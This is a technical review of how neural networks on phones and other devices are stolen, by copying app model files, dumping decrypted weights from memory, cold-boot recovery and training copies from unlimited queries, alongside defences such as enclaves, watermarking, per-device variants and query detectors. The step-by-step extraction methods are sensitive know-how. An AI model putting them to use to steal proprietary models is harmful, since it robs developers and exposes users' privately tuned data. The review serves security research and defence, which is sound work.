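# Stealing neural networks from devices the attacker holds: which attacks still work and which defences survive

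## What does an attacker gain by holding the device?

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means obtaining a neural network's weights, or a copy that behaves like the network, without the owner's permission. Much of the research on it concerns remote services, where a server runs the model and sends customers only the answers to their inputs. But companies increasingly put their models on phones, cars, cameras and other devices that their customers own. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift for large language models (LLMs, networks that generate text) to worries about privacy, regulation, delay and dependence on outside providers. Running the model locally eases these worries, but it also gives everyone who buys the device the model's weights in some form.

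### From the server to the phone

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of other numbers, the weights, adds an offset to each result and applies a simple fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. To train the network, developers run it on examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Anyone who has the final weights and the arrangement of the layers (the architecture) has the model.

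Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, which produces a general model called the pretrained base. Apple's technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence (2025) describes a base of about 3 billion weights. Apple trained it on roughly 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), refined it with further training, and compressed the weights to 2 bits each so that the model runs on a phone. The compressed weights take up about 750 megabytes. Apple has since replaced that generation with a new family developed with Google, which also runs on both devices and servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that the larger of the two on-device models now has 20 billion weights. The device keeps them in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time.

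Tuning is further training that adapts the base to a task or a user. It can change every weight, but on small devices developers usually prefer something cheaper, and the common choice is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices. *Orion* (2026), a paper on programming the neural-network processor in Apple's chips, writes the calculation as

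Y = XW + α(XA)B

where X is the layer's input, W the fixed base matrix with d rows and d columns, A a matrix of d rows and r columns, B a matrix of r rows and d columns, and α a scaling factor. The rank r is much smaller than d. With d = 2,048 and r = 32, W contains about 4.2 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 131,000, or 3% as many. The pair A and B is the LoRA adapter. *Orion* compiles the base weights into the program and passes the adapter in at run time, as an ordinary input, so that the device can switch adapters without recompiling anything. A thief who already has the base needs only the small part.

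The owner usually tunes the model on a server and ships the result. Phones have begun to tune models too, as the titles of *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) and *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) suggest (an NPU is a processor for neural-network arithmetic). *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes another way to personalise a model, in which a second network generates the adapter.

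### Who would be robbed

So one phone can contain several different secrets, and they have different owners.

The most expensive thing an attacker can steal from a device is a proprietary base model, such as Apple's. *Unlocking the Edge deployment and ondevice acceleration of multi-LoRA enabled one-for-all foundational LLM* (2026) describes another example, a proprietary model that runs on smartphones with several LoRA adapters and no cloud service. The victim is the company that paid for the pretraining, and the obvious suspect is the device's own user or a competitor who buys the device. If every device carries the same base model, an attacker needs to extract it from only one.

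The base model is often one that anyone can download. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains rank-32 LoRA adapters on top of LLaMA 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and StableLM2 1.6B. A company that builds a product this way has only its private tuning to protect, along with the data and labour behind it. The likely attackers are the same as before, but they already have most of the finished model.

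When a device has changed its weights using its user's own data, the user is the victim if those weights are stolen. Huang and colleagues warn that continuous adaptation on a device may leak private data. The thief is someone who took the device or broke into it remotely. A screen lock may keep the thief from the personal weights, but it won't stop a user who wants the manufacturer's base model, since the user knows the passcode. Both threats can arise from the same feature, because letting a user tune a proprietary base model on the device also gives that user another way to probe it.

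### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out the goals that most later work uses. The easiest is accuracy, where the attacker wants a copy (the surrogate model) that gives the correct answer as often as possible. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the model under attack (the victim model), mistakes included. The two goals differ whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs and the copy on 95%, they must disagree on at least 5%, so the copy's fidelity is at most 95% even though it does the task better than the victim.

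An attacker who wants to use or sell the model without paying for its development needs only accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who uses the copy to prepare a second attack, such as designing inputs that fool the original model or finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. High fidelity is also hard to achieve. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy reached at most 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all of the training data and the training settings.

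Functional equivalence is a stricter goal than fidelity on typical inputs, because the copy must match the victim on every possible input. Exact extraction is stricter still and requires the copy to have the victim's own weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that for many networks, including those that use ReLU, an attacker can't recover the exact weights from answers alone. For example, doubling a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. Queries can therefore only narrow the victim down to a family of equivalent networks. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on provoking errors in the hardware while the network runs, restates this result only for attackers who see just inputs and outputs and don't cause such errors. Someone holding the device may be able to observe more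 than that, or to cause errors.

With black-box access, the attacker chooses inputs and sees outputs, which may include a probability for every class. Label-only access is a more restricted form in which the attacker sees only the predicted class. White-box access means seeing the weights, which can make a model much easier to fool. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a survey by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that converted compiled phone models back into an editable form. Attempts to fool the models then succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for ordinary black-box attempts.

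### Three levels of attacker

Some developers leave the model in a file that the user can copy. To prevent this, developers can put the model in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of the processor whose code and data the operating system cannot read. Arm's TrustZone, found in many phones, and Intel's SGX are examples. If an enclave works as intended and contains the whole model, even a user with complete control of the operating system has only black-box access.

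An attacker who holds the device can measure side channels, which leak information through power use, electromagnetic emission, timing or memory access instead of through the output. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) explains that every running program affects the chip's power consumption, and that the effect depends on the data the chip is handling. A trace is one recording of such a signal during one run of the model.

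How much a defence is worth depends on which of these things the attacker can do, and it helps to fix three levels.

A software attacker controls the operating system and every ordinary program on the device, and so can feed the model any input, read files and unprotected memory, and watch whatever passes in and out of the enclave. An owner can learn a good deal without breaking any protection. Simon chose not to open any model files and left his Mac's system protection on, but could see which parts of which files the model read, how much memory it took and how much power it drew. Some side channels need no laboratory equipment. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified network architectures from timing records on mobile graphics processors (GPUs), with 97.2% accuracy even when the names of the operations had been scrambled. Knowing the architecture does not reveal the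 weights, but it makes other attacks easier.

A measuring attacker can do all this and also record power use or electromagnetic emissions, typically with a probe near the chip. Joud and colleagues assume this setting and add that the attacker may work on a clone of the target device, which for a mass-market product means buying a second one.

A hardware attacker goes further by opening the device and reading its memory chips or the buses, the wires that carry data between memory and processor. An enclave that shuts out the operating system may do little to stop this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that TrustZone does not itself encrypt main memory, so an attacker who reads the memory directly can find sensitive data there unencrypted.

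These levels describe what an attacker can do, but give little indication of how much money or time the attacker would spend. A rival company might pay for a laboratory to get at a valuable base model, but few phone thieves would do the same for one person's adapter. Still, if researchers have tested a defence only against a software attacker, even good results don't show that it would withstand a probe.

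### What the remote service had that the device lacks

By contrast, someone attacking a model over the internet typically works within a query budget, because the provider charges for queries or limits their rate (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The provider can also keep logs, look for suspicious patterns of queries, make its answers less precise and require users to identify themselves.

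Most of these protections depend on a server that sees the queries, and a model that runs entirely on the device has no such server. The attacker can send as many queries as the hardware can answer, paying only for electricity. At a tenth of a second per answer, that is 864,000 queries a day. Nobody can cut off access by closing an account, so it lasts as long as the device does. The developer can still use software on the device to make answers less precise or limit the query rate, but those protections then have to withstand a software attacker.

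The attacker can also run the same chosen input thousands of times. This greatly helps an attacker who takes measurements, because a single trace is noisy and averaging many traces of the same calculation removes much of the noise. It helps only modestly if the attacker sees just the answers, since many models return the same answer each time.

An attacker who holds the device can also keep it offline to avoid updates and go on attacking the old version, whereas a cloud provider can fix a flaw for all customers at once. A developer can regain some control by making the app contact a server before it runs, but then the app no longer works offline, which was one of the reasons for moving the model to the device.

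Holding the device does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, and it does not reveal the training data. If an enclave contains the whole model and releases only a label, an attacker using only software may see less per query than a customer of an online service that returns more detailed outputs. The attacker still gains time, privacy and the option of a physical attack.

### How researchers have divided the subject

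The literature does not yet fully account for an attacker who holds the device. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into five classes: query-based attacks, data-driven attacks (which rely on outside data), side-channel attacks, gradient-based attacks (which use information about how small changes would alter the model's output or error), and methods specific to text, images or graphs. They present the classes partly as a sequence, in which attackers query the model while they can, turn to other data as access tightens, and resort to side channels when both run short. That order makes sense for a remote service, but an attacker who holds the device can query it and take side-channel measurements in the same afternoon. Joud and colleagues expect combining the two to make extraction easier than using either method alone.

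Tsiatsikas and colleagues systematically review 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers from 2019 to 2025, all on models running on devices. They use six categories of attack: physical, intellectual property, adversarial (fooling the model), data privacy, integrity (tampering) and availability. Their headline finding is that about a quarter of the attack papers concern intellectual property, against half of the defence papers. The gap is wider in their detailed counts, at 4 of the 17 attack papers and 27 of the 44 defence papers (61%).

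The mismatch is real but probably smaller than it looks. The review classifies attacks by their main technique, not their purpose, and both papers in its physical category use side channels to learn a model's architecture. Counting those two as attacks on the model itself raises that group from 4 to 6 of the 17 attack papers, or about 35%, a large change because there are so few papers.

A more serious limitation is that the review excludes training on the device. It covers models that are trained before they reach the device and only run there, including proprietary base models and models privately tuned on a server. Its counts therefore don't measure how much research there is on attacking or protecting a model while a phone is tuning it.

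## Can the weights simply be copied off the device?

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy the file that contains it. The thief needs no queries or measuring equipment and gets the victim's actual weights. An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can download and unpack with free tools. If the app runs a neural network, the package usually includes the model file.

Many model files have a standard ending, such as ".tflite" for TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for running networks on phones. Others have arbitrary names. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. Their search program therefore also looked at folder names, file sizes and the software libraries that run networks.

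### How many apps leave the file open

Sun and colleagues ran this program on 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To tell whether a model was encrypted, they measured the file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files look random and score close to 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) contained unencrypted models. In one of the Chinese stores, 66% of these apps had encrypted models, compared with 26% on Google Play. This may be partly because some suppliers, such as the face-recognition company SenseTime, build encryption into the software they sell to app developers.

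In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review), Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same program on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They report that 48.81% of the model files were stored in the package without encryption, or 33.83% if each distinct model counts only once. They call this the "success rate", but it is not the share of apps that leak or the share of protected models that an attacker opened.

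In the newest of these surveys, part of *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with TFLite models. Those apps contained 1,345 unencrypted model files and 21 encrypted ones.

| Survey | What it counts | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 model files | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 16,500 model files | 48.81% |
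| Nayan and colleagues | about 3,000 distinct models | 33.83% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,366 TFLite model files | 98.5% |

(The 65% comes from the paper's counts, 4,254 of 6,522, although its text gives 77%.) The figures do not form a trend, because each survey counted something different. The 98.5% probably overstates the problem, because Huang and colleagues covered only one format, in the store where Sun and colleagues had found the least encryption. They also searched for files with standard names, so they could have missed encrypted files with arbitrary names. Still, developers clearly kept shipping unencrypted models for years after the first survey. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 large vendors, five replied, and one of those had not known that its models could leak.

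### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption protects the weights only until the app needs them. An ordinary processor can't run the network on encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into memory first, and the key has to be stored on the phone or sent to it. A software attacker can wait for the app to decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that inserts extra code into a running app. By default, it copies large blocks of memory just before the app releases them, because by then the app has finished loading and decrypting the model. This was enough for 12 of the 15 extracted models the paper lists. The tool recognises a model by the typical words and markers of its format. If the format is unknown, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file, since programmers usually reserve that much space for the decrypted version.

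Extra layers of encryption didn't help. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the bundle again, but the models were still readable in memory. A malware-detection app encrypted the model's inputs so that a thief wouldn't know what to feed it, but Sun and colleagues read those from memory too.

The researchers tried 82 apps. They never got the model to run in 53 of them, often because the app demanded a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the other 29, which is 62% (the paper prints 66%). Many apps share the same purchased models, so those 18 successes affected 347 apps. The researchers deliberately chose popular models in the Chinese stores, so the 62% is not an estimate for all encrypted apps.

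When Nayan and colleagues repeated the attack on 10 encrypted models, they recovered none of them completely. This is weak evidence that defences had improved, because the obstacles they list are mostly old ones. Some apps wouldn't accept the inserted code, others required a registration that the researchers could not complete, and the tool had trouble finding where a model begins and ends in memory. A year later Huang and colleagues recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models they tested, while the older method of Sun and colleagues recovered only 7. Many of the blocks that the older method copied lacked the description of the model's inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues filled this gap by recording the data that the app exchanged with its model. In about a minute, they extracted an encrypted model for recognising skin cancer from an app with more than 100,000 downloads.

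Encryption is still worth having because it adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption also stops anyone from harvesting thousands of models automatically, because an attacker has to get each app running and deal with its peculiarities. But it will not stop a competitor who wants one particular model, because a few days of a skilled engineer's time costs far less than licensing a model or developing one. Sun and colleagues quote a supplier's price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, and estimate that developing a model from scratch costs about $772,000.

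All four app collections in this section are from Android, and most of the models are small. The ones that Sun and colleagues list range from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes. A language model of several hundred megabytes takes longer to copy, but the processor that runs it must also be able to read its weights. Running the whole model in an enclave would keep the decrypted weights away from the operating system. This is impractical for many apps, because 54% of those with models also use the GPU, which an enclave cannot easily reach.

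### Reading the memory of a locked device

Reading memory this way requires control of the device's software, which a thief with a locked device may not have. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an attack that doesn't need this control. Their target was a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, feeding a model to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. They assumed that the owner had set a password and encrypted both the storage card and the model.

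The researchers used a cold-boot attack. Memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but it loses them much more slowly when it is very cold. The attacker chills the memory, restarts the computer with different software, and copies what remains before anything overwrites it. The researchers recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C, and only 62% at −10 °C.

A few wrong bits can ruin a network, because flipping one bit in a weight's exponent can turn 0.1 into an astronomically large number. Trained weights rarely fall outside the range from −5 to 5, so Won and colleagues repeatedly halved any weight outside that range until it fell inside. They also used the strict syntax of the architecture description to repair errors in it, and succeeded every time. The repaired copies of six small image classifiers lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. One copy was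 also close enough to the original to be useful for preparing further attacks, because 97.66% of the inputs designed to fool one of the two models also fooled the other.

At the higher error rates from earlier cold-boot research, simulated copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues then trained the damaged copies further on the victim model's answers to images from a different source, which reduced the accuracy loss on the harder of two image tasks to about 3% to 14%.

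The reported equipment cost was under $10, compared with $1,000 or more for attacks that use power or electromagnetic measurements. But the attack depended on a start-up sequence that left the old memory contents in place, and a manufacturer can change that sequence to clear them. An attack on one hobby computer is also weak evidence about a current phone. The narrower lesson that lasts is that file encryption didn't prevent the attack, for the same reason as in the apps.

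### Files that are hard to read

Some developers scramble the model file instead of encrypting it, or do both. Nayan and colleagues describe tools that remove all the descriptive text from a model and others that turn it into program code. One inserts an extra input, so that the model gives wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret value. Measures like these are called obfuscation. They make a model harder to understand, but the phone must still be able to run it, and a thief who only wants to use the model can often run it in the same way without understanding it. This is why Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection. (Obfuscation in which an enclave corrects the scrambled results is a different and stronger idea.)

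Model formats for phones also hinder attackers by accident. The software that runs a TFLite model computes outputs but not gradients, which describe how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result. An attacker needs gradients to train the model further, and they are very useful for designing inputs that produce wrong outputs.

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a barrier this is, using 244 TFLite models from Google Play apps. Chaining together existing conversion programs turned only 16 of them (6.6%) into PyTorch, a format that researchers use for training. Most of the failures came from changes that developers make to speed up a model on a phone, such as storing weights as small whole numbers, which PyTorch can't use in gradient calculations. Zhou and colleagues wrote a tool that automatically removes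 or translates the incompatible parts, which raised the success rate to 92.6%. In most cases the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. This is the conversion tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe. Attack inputs designed with its help succeeded far more often than earlier ones and needed changes a hundred times smaller.

### Marking the model so that a theft can be proved

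Since copying is so hard to prevent, an owner may want a way to prove that it happened. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner can test for. For example, the owner might train an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a small square appears in the corner of a picture. Copies of the model keep this behaviour, so the owner can check a suspect app by showing it marked pictures.

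Developers normally add a watermark during training, which many app developers don't know how to do. Huang and colleagues designed their tool, THEMIS, so that an app store could add one to a finished app. It extracts the model, rebuilds the file in a form that allows changes, alters one layer and reassembles the app. To choose the new weights without gradients, it feeds marked pictures through the network and records what enters the final layer (a matrix T, with one row per picture) and what comes out. The outputs are scores for each class, and the tool swaps two of them in each row so that the false class wins. It then calculates

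W′ = T⁺(S′ − b)

where S′ contains the altered scores, b is the layer's existing offset, and T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T, which gives the best-fitting weights W′ when no exact solution exists.

In laboratory tests, more than 80% of marked pictures produced the intended wrong answer, well above the 40% that Huang and colleagues require as proof. The model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the store had plenty of suitable data, but between 3.5 and 12.8 points when the store had none and had to make up its own training pictures. One traffic-sign classifier fell from 88% to 75%, a loss few developers would accept in a driving app. THEMIS marked 327 of the 403 real apps (81%) without breaking them. Most of the other apps either resisted repackaging or used unknown decryption methods.

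It is less clear whether the watermark would survive a determined thief. Huang and colleagues used three methods to train new copies from a marked model's answers, and report that they could still detect the watermark in the copies. They did not test whether further training or deleting some weights would remove it, arguing that phone models do not allow either. This argument is weak, because THEMIS itself makes the files writable and the tool of Zhou and colleagues restores gradients to most TFLite models. Even a permanent watermark is useful only if the stolen model appears somewhere the owner can query it, so it would not expose a competitor who studies the model in private.

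### Why one copied device endangers the others

Every customer normally receives the same model file, so a thief who copies it from one phone has the model running on all the others. An attacker can use the copy to design an input that makes the model give a wrong result, then use that input against other people's devices. Different companies sometimes use the same model too. Sun and colleagues found one model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, in 81 apps. More than 100 of the apps they surveyed used on-device models for banking and loans.

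Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. In a preliminary test on one small network, they found that existing defences offered some protection when the attacker had no copy of the protected model. When the attacker had a copy, every defence failed except retraining the model with different settings for each device. In the main experiments, retraining stopped only 44% of the carried-over inputs when the alterations were small and 30% when they were large, while the common defence of training the model on deceptive inputs in advance stopped none.

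Retraining a model for every customer would be very expensive, so Zhang and colleagues propose VeilNN, which generates a different version for each user from a single trained model. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, and it inserts, splits and merges layers to disguise the architecture. It also changes the weights themselves. To do this it writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

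where U and V describe directions and the diagonal matrix Σ gives the strength of each direction. VeilNN then adds different random noise to Σ in each version.

The changed weights must provide most of the protection. The cancelling neurons and rearranged layers are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, and an input that fools one version will fool every other version that gives the same answers. The paper also gives a mathematical bound on the success of a carried-over attack, which falls as the cosine of the angle between the two versions' best attack directions falls. But the derivation assumes small noise. If the noise changes no weight by more than 10%, the cosine can't fall below about 0.98, which would barely lower the bound, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

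At the recommended settings, VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% of carried-over inputs across five kinds of attack, with a range of 43.74% to 57.71%. The modified models lost an average of 3.29% of their accuracy. The original model must also stay secret, because attackers who had it succeeded against the modified versions 80% of the time.

VeilNN protects the other users more than it protects the owner. Each modified version is nearly as accurate as the original, so a thief can still copy one to use or sell.

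### What changes when the device tunes the model

All of these studies copied finished models rather than models a phone was still tuning, so we can only infer what tuning adds by reasoning from how training works.

A device that only runs a model can treat the weights file as read-only and check it against the developer's signature. This doesn't work if the device also tunes the model, because it has to write new weights that the developer can't sign in advance. If the app encrypts the new weights, it needs a key for writing as well as reading, and it does both on hardware the attacker holds.

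Tuning also puts more numbers in memory. The training program computes a gradient for every weight it changes, and the popular optimiser Adam (the rule that turns gradients into updates) keeps two running averages per weight. For the adapter in the *Orion* example, which has 131,000 weights, that adds about 393,000 numbers for a single layer. These values have to stay available while training continues, so an attacker may have much longer to find them than while the model gives one quick answer. The gradients also depend directly on the user's data, so an attacker who copies them may learn something about that data as well as about the model.

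Tuning could also weaken a watermark, because it changes weights after the owner has added the mark. But it makes each device's model slightly different, which might give some of the protection that Zhang and colleagues got from retraining. With LoRA this protection may be small, because every device still has the same base weights under its own adapter.

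## How much can be stolen by querying a model without limit?

Even if an enclave hides the whole model, the device's owner can train a new network to imitate the model's answers. In some cases the owner can also calculate the weights from those answers, except for the order and scaling of the neurons, which can change without affecting the answers.

### Copying by training

The attacker collects inputs such as photographs, feeds them to the victim and records what comes back. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these pairs, as though the victim's answers were correct. If the victim returns a probability for every class, the training tries to minimise this loss for each input x:

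L = −Σₖ pₖ(x) log qₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the victim's probability for class k and qₖ(x) is the surrogate's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the victim returns only a label c, a single term remains:

L = −log q_c(x)

Suppose the victim model rates a picture as 60% cat, 35% dog and 5% fox. An attacker who sees all three numbers learns that the picture is near the model's boundary between cats and dogs, while one who sees only the label "cat" needs more pictures to find that boundary.

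*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) is the best-known early attack of this kind on image classifiers. It queries the victim with natural pictures from other datasets and can use a learning program to choose the most useful ones. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a strong baseline if the pictures resemble the victim's training data.

Later researchers disagreed about what else makes such attacks succeed, partly because each group tested its own method under its own conditions. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) therefore tested 180 configurations of the attack on each of three victims. The victims sorted small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and returned only labels. The table shows the fidelity of one surrogate already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of pictures. Its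 victim, trained only on CIFAR-10, was 93.61% accurate. The times assume a device that answers 30 queries a second.

| Queries | Time | Victim's own training pictures | Similar pictures (CINIC-10) | Computer-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 seconds | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 3 minutes | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 6 minutes | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 11 minutes | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
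| 45,000 | 25 minutes | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

The column for the victim's own pictures is closer to an upper limit than a realistic threat, since few attackers have the training data. CINIC-10 is a better guide because it contains other pictures of the same ten kinds of object, which an attacker could collect.

Only part of the copy's skill came from the victim. A smaller surrogate trained from scratch on 1,000 of the victim's own images reached only 51% fidelity, compared with 82.5% for the copy in the table. Prior training on public data probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who has the pretrained model the victim was built from has a further advantage.

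Oliynyk and colleagues found that knowing the victim's architecture mattered less than earlier work had suggested. With few queries, a smaller surrogate sometimes beat one with the victim's architecture. They also found that accurate victims are easier to copy faithfully, because surrogates learn correct answers far better than mistakes. When victim and surrogate had the same architecture and the attacker had 45,000 of the original pictures, the surrogates matched 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Making a model less accurate doesn't protect it, but an attacker who wants to reproduce its particular mistakes will find them hard to learn this way.

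### What a small query budget hides

Studies of enclaves often allow the attacker a number of queries worth less than 1% of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 1% is 500. A device that answers 30 queries a second gets through 500 in 17 seconds, and in a day it answers

30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000 queries.

That speed is plausible for a model that processes video, though a large language model would be much slower.

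The query budget matters when a study claims that a defence gives "black-box security", which usually means that an attacker who sees the unprotected parts of the model does no better than one who sees only its answers. The study tests this by training a surrogate on a fixed number of answers. If that number is 500, the study has compared the defence with a very weak black-box attack. The smallest budget in the table is twice as large, and raising it to 45,000 queries adds 18 percentage points of fidelity with similar pictures and 11 with generated ones. Even if the defence hides everything except the answers, an attacker can get a good copy from the answers alone in half an hour.

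Using millions more queries doesn't always produce a much more accurate copy. Oliynyk and colleagues collected results from earlier label-only attacks that had no real pictures and generated their own inputs. The best of these used 8 million queries, which take the device about three days to answer, and produced a copy with 87.93% accuracy from a victim with 95.54%. Another attack used 20 million queries and reached only 78.72%. When one research group increased its queries from 1.6 million to 17.6 million, accuracy rose only from 73.10% to 73.81%.

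By comparison, Oliynyk and colleagues got about 77% fidelity from 45,000 random pictures that they made with a public image generator. They got slightly more, 78.6%, from 10,000 pictures chosen for how informative they were likely to be. To choose them, they repeatedly trained a provisional copy, used it to rank the remaining pictures, and queried the model with the top-ranked ones.

An attacker with unlimited queries can still run short of informative inputs. A fair test of a device would use realistic pictures and increase the number of queries until the stolen copy stops improving.

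### Defences designed for a server

A query limit has to be counted inside an enclave, because a software attacker can remove or reset a counter in the app. Even in an enclave, restarting the device may erase the count. If the enclave saves the count in ordinary storage, the attacker can replace the file with an older one that has a lower count, even if the file is encrypted. A reliable limit therefore needs hardware that can store a number and never let it go down.

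The limit also has to allow normal use. A model that checks a face 100 times a day would take 450 days to answer 45,000 queries, so a strict daily limit would slow a thief considerably, unless the thief buys several devices. But a camera that analyses 30 frames a second answers 45,000 queries in 25 minutes of ordinary filming.

A detector looks for suspicious queries instead of just counting them. PRADA, an older detector, measures the distances between an account's successive queries and checks whether those distances follow a bell curve. This works against attackers who send slightly altered versions of the same pictures, but Mei and colleagues found that it misses attackers who send natural pictures. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an attacker who sent pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. At a setting that accepted 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted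 95.5% of the attacker's.

Their own detector, D-ADD, keeps a window of each account's most recent queries, often only 16. For each class c it compares the features of those pictures (the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer) with the features of the training pictures:

d_c = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½]

μᵣ and Σᵣ are the average and covariance (the pattern of variation) of the training features, μₐ and Σₐ are those of the account's queries, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the weighted sum over the classes is too large, the service returns a random label. In the same CIFAR-10 test, D-ADD accepted 0.03% of the attacker's queries. When the honest users' pictures came from a different source than the training data, that share rose to 3–6%.

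D-ADD would need an enclave to work on a device, because the owner could otherwise delete the window of stored queries. The window is small enough to keep there, since 64 queries take up about 64 kilobytes. Mei and colleagues fill each new window with training examples so that honest users don't get random labels at the start. If a restart created a new window, the device's owner could keep restarting the enclave before the detector was triggered. The enclave would therefore have to save the window in storage that the owner can't restore to an earlier state.

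Researchers also disagree about what a detector can catch. D-ADD assumes that an attacker's pictures resemble the training data less than an honest user's do. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that pictures like theirs should not raise an alarm, because honest customers send the same kind. Mei and colleagues reply in effect that anyone with enough such pictures could train a good model without stealing one. This reply underrates the work of labelling, since a competitor may have a million unlabelled street photographs, which the victim's model will label for free.

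An enclave can add noise to its outputs without keeping a record of past queries. Most defences of this kind distort the probabilities but leave the most likely class unchanged, since honest users would otherwise get wrong answers. Mei and colleagues point out that an attacker can remove such noise by keeping only the top label. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels themselves, and in most cases the copy got worse by no more than a percentage point. If the enclave draws fresh noise for each query, the attacker can also repeat a query and take the most common answer.

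Returning only labels is more useful, and again the enclave doesn't need to count queries. Two of the earlier attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues list used the same number of queries with and without probabilities. With 20 million queries, losing the probabilities reduced one copy's accuracy from 91.34% to 78.72%. With 8 million, the other copy's accuracy fell from 91.24% to 84.51%. But the attacks in the table above used only labels, so an attacker with good pictures can still steal a lot despite this defence. Some apps also need the probabilities, for example to decide when to ask the user for a better photograph.

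Differentially private training works without a server or an enclave, because it acts before the model is shipped. The training program limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to the updates. The aim is to satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible results, and ε and δ are small numbers. In other words, nobody should be able to tell much from the finished model about whether a particular record was in the training data. This is valuable if someone's phone has tuned the model on private messages. It doesn't conceal what the model does, and Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, say that it does not by itself prevent extraction.

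They nevertheless conclude from an experiment that the noise makes stealing harder. The victim was a small network trained on one set of time-series recordings, and the attacker saw only labels. When the attacker could query 30% of the test set, plus an equal number of artificial variations, the copy trailed the victim by 9.7 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 2.4 at the highest. The noise also reduced the victim's accuracy from about 72% to 60%. These figures suggest that the noise lowered the accuracy an attacker could copy without making the copy fall further behind the victim.

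Trieu and colleagues also discuss methods for computing on encrypted data. These protect the weights during the calculation, but if the attacker can read the model's answers, those answers are as useful for training a copy as an unprotected model's.

### Calculating the weights from the answers

A surrogate only approximates the victim. Exact extraction instead relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The inputs divide into regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The regions meet where a neuron switches on or off, and an input on such a border is called a critical point. The output's slope changes abruptly there, and an attacker who can see the output as a precise number can detect the change.

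Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 1

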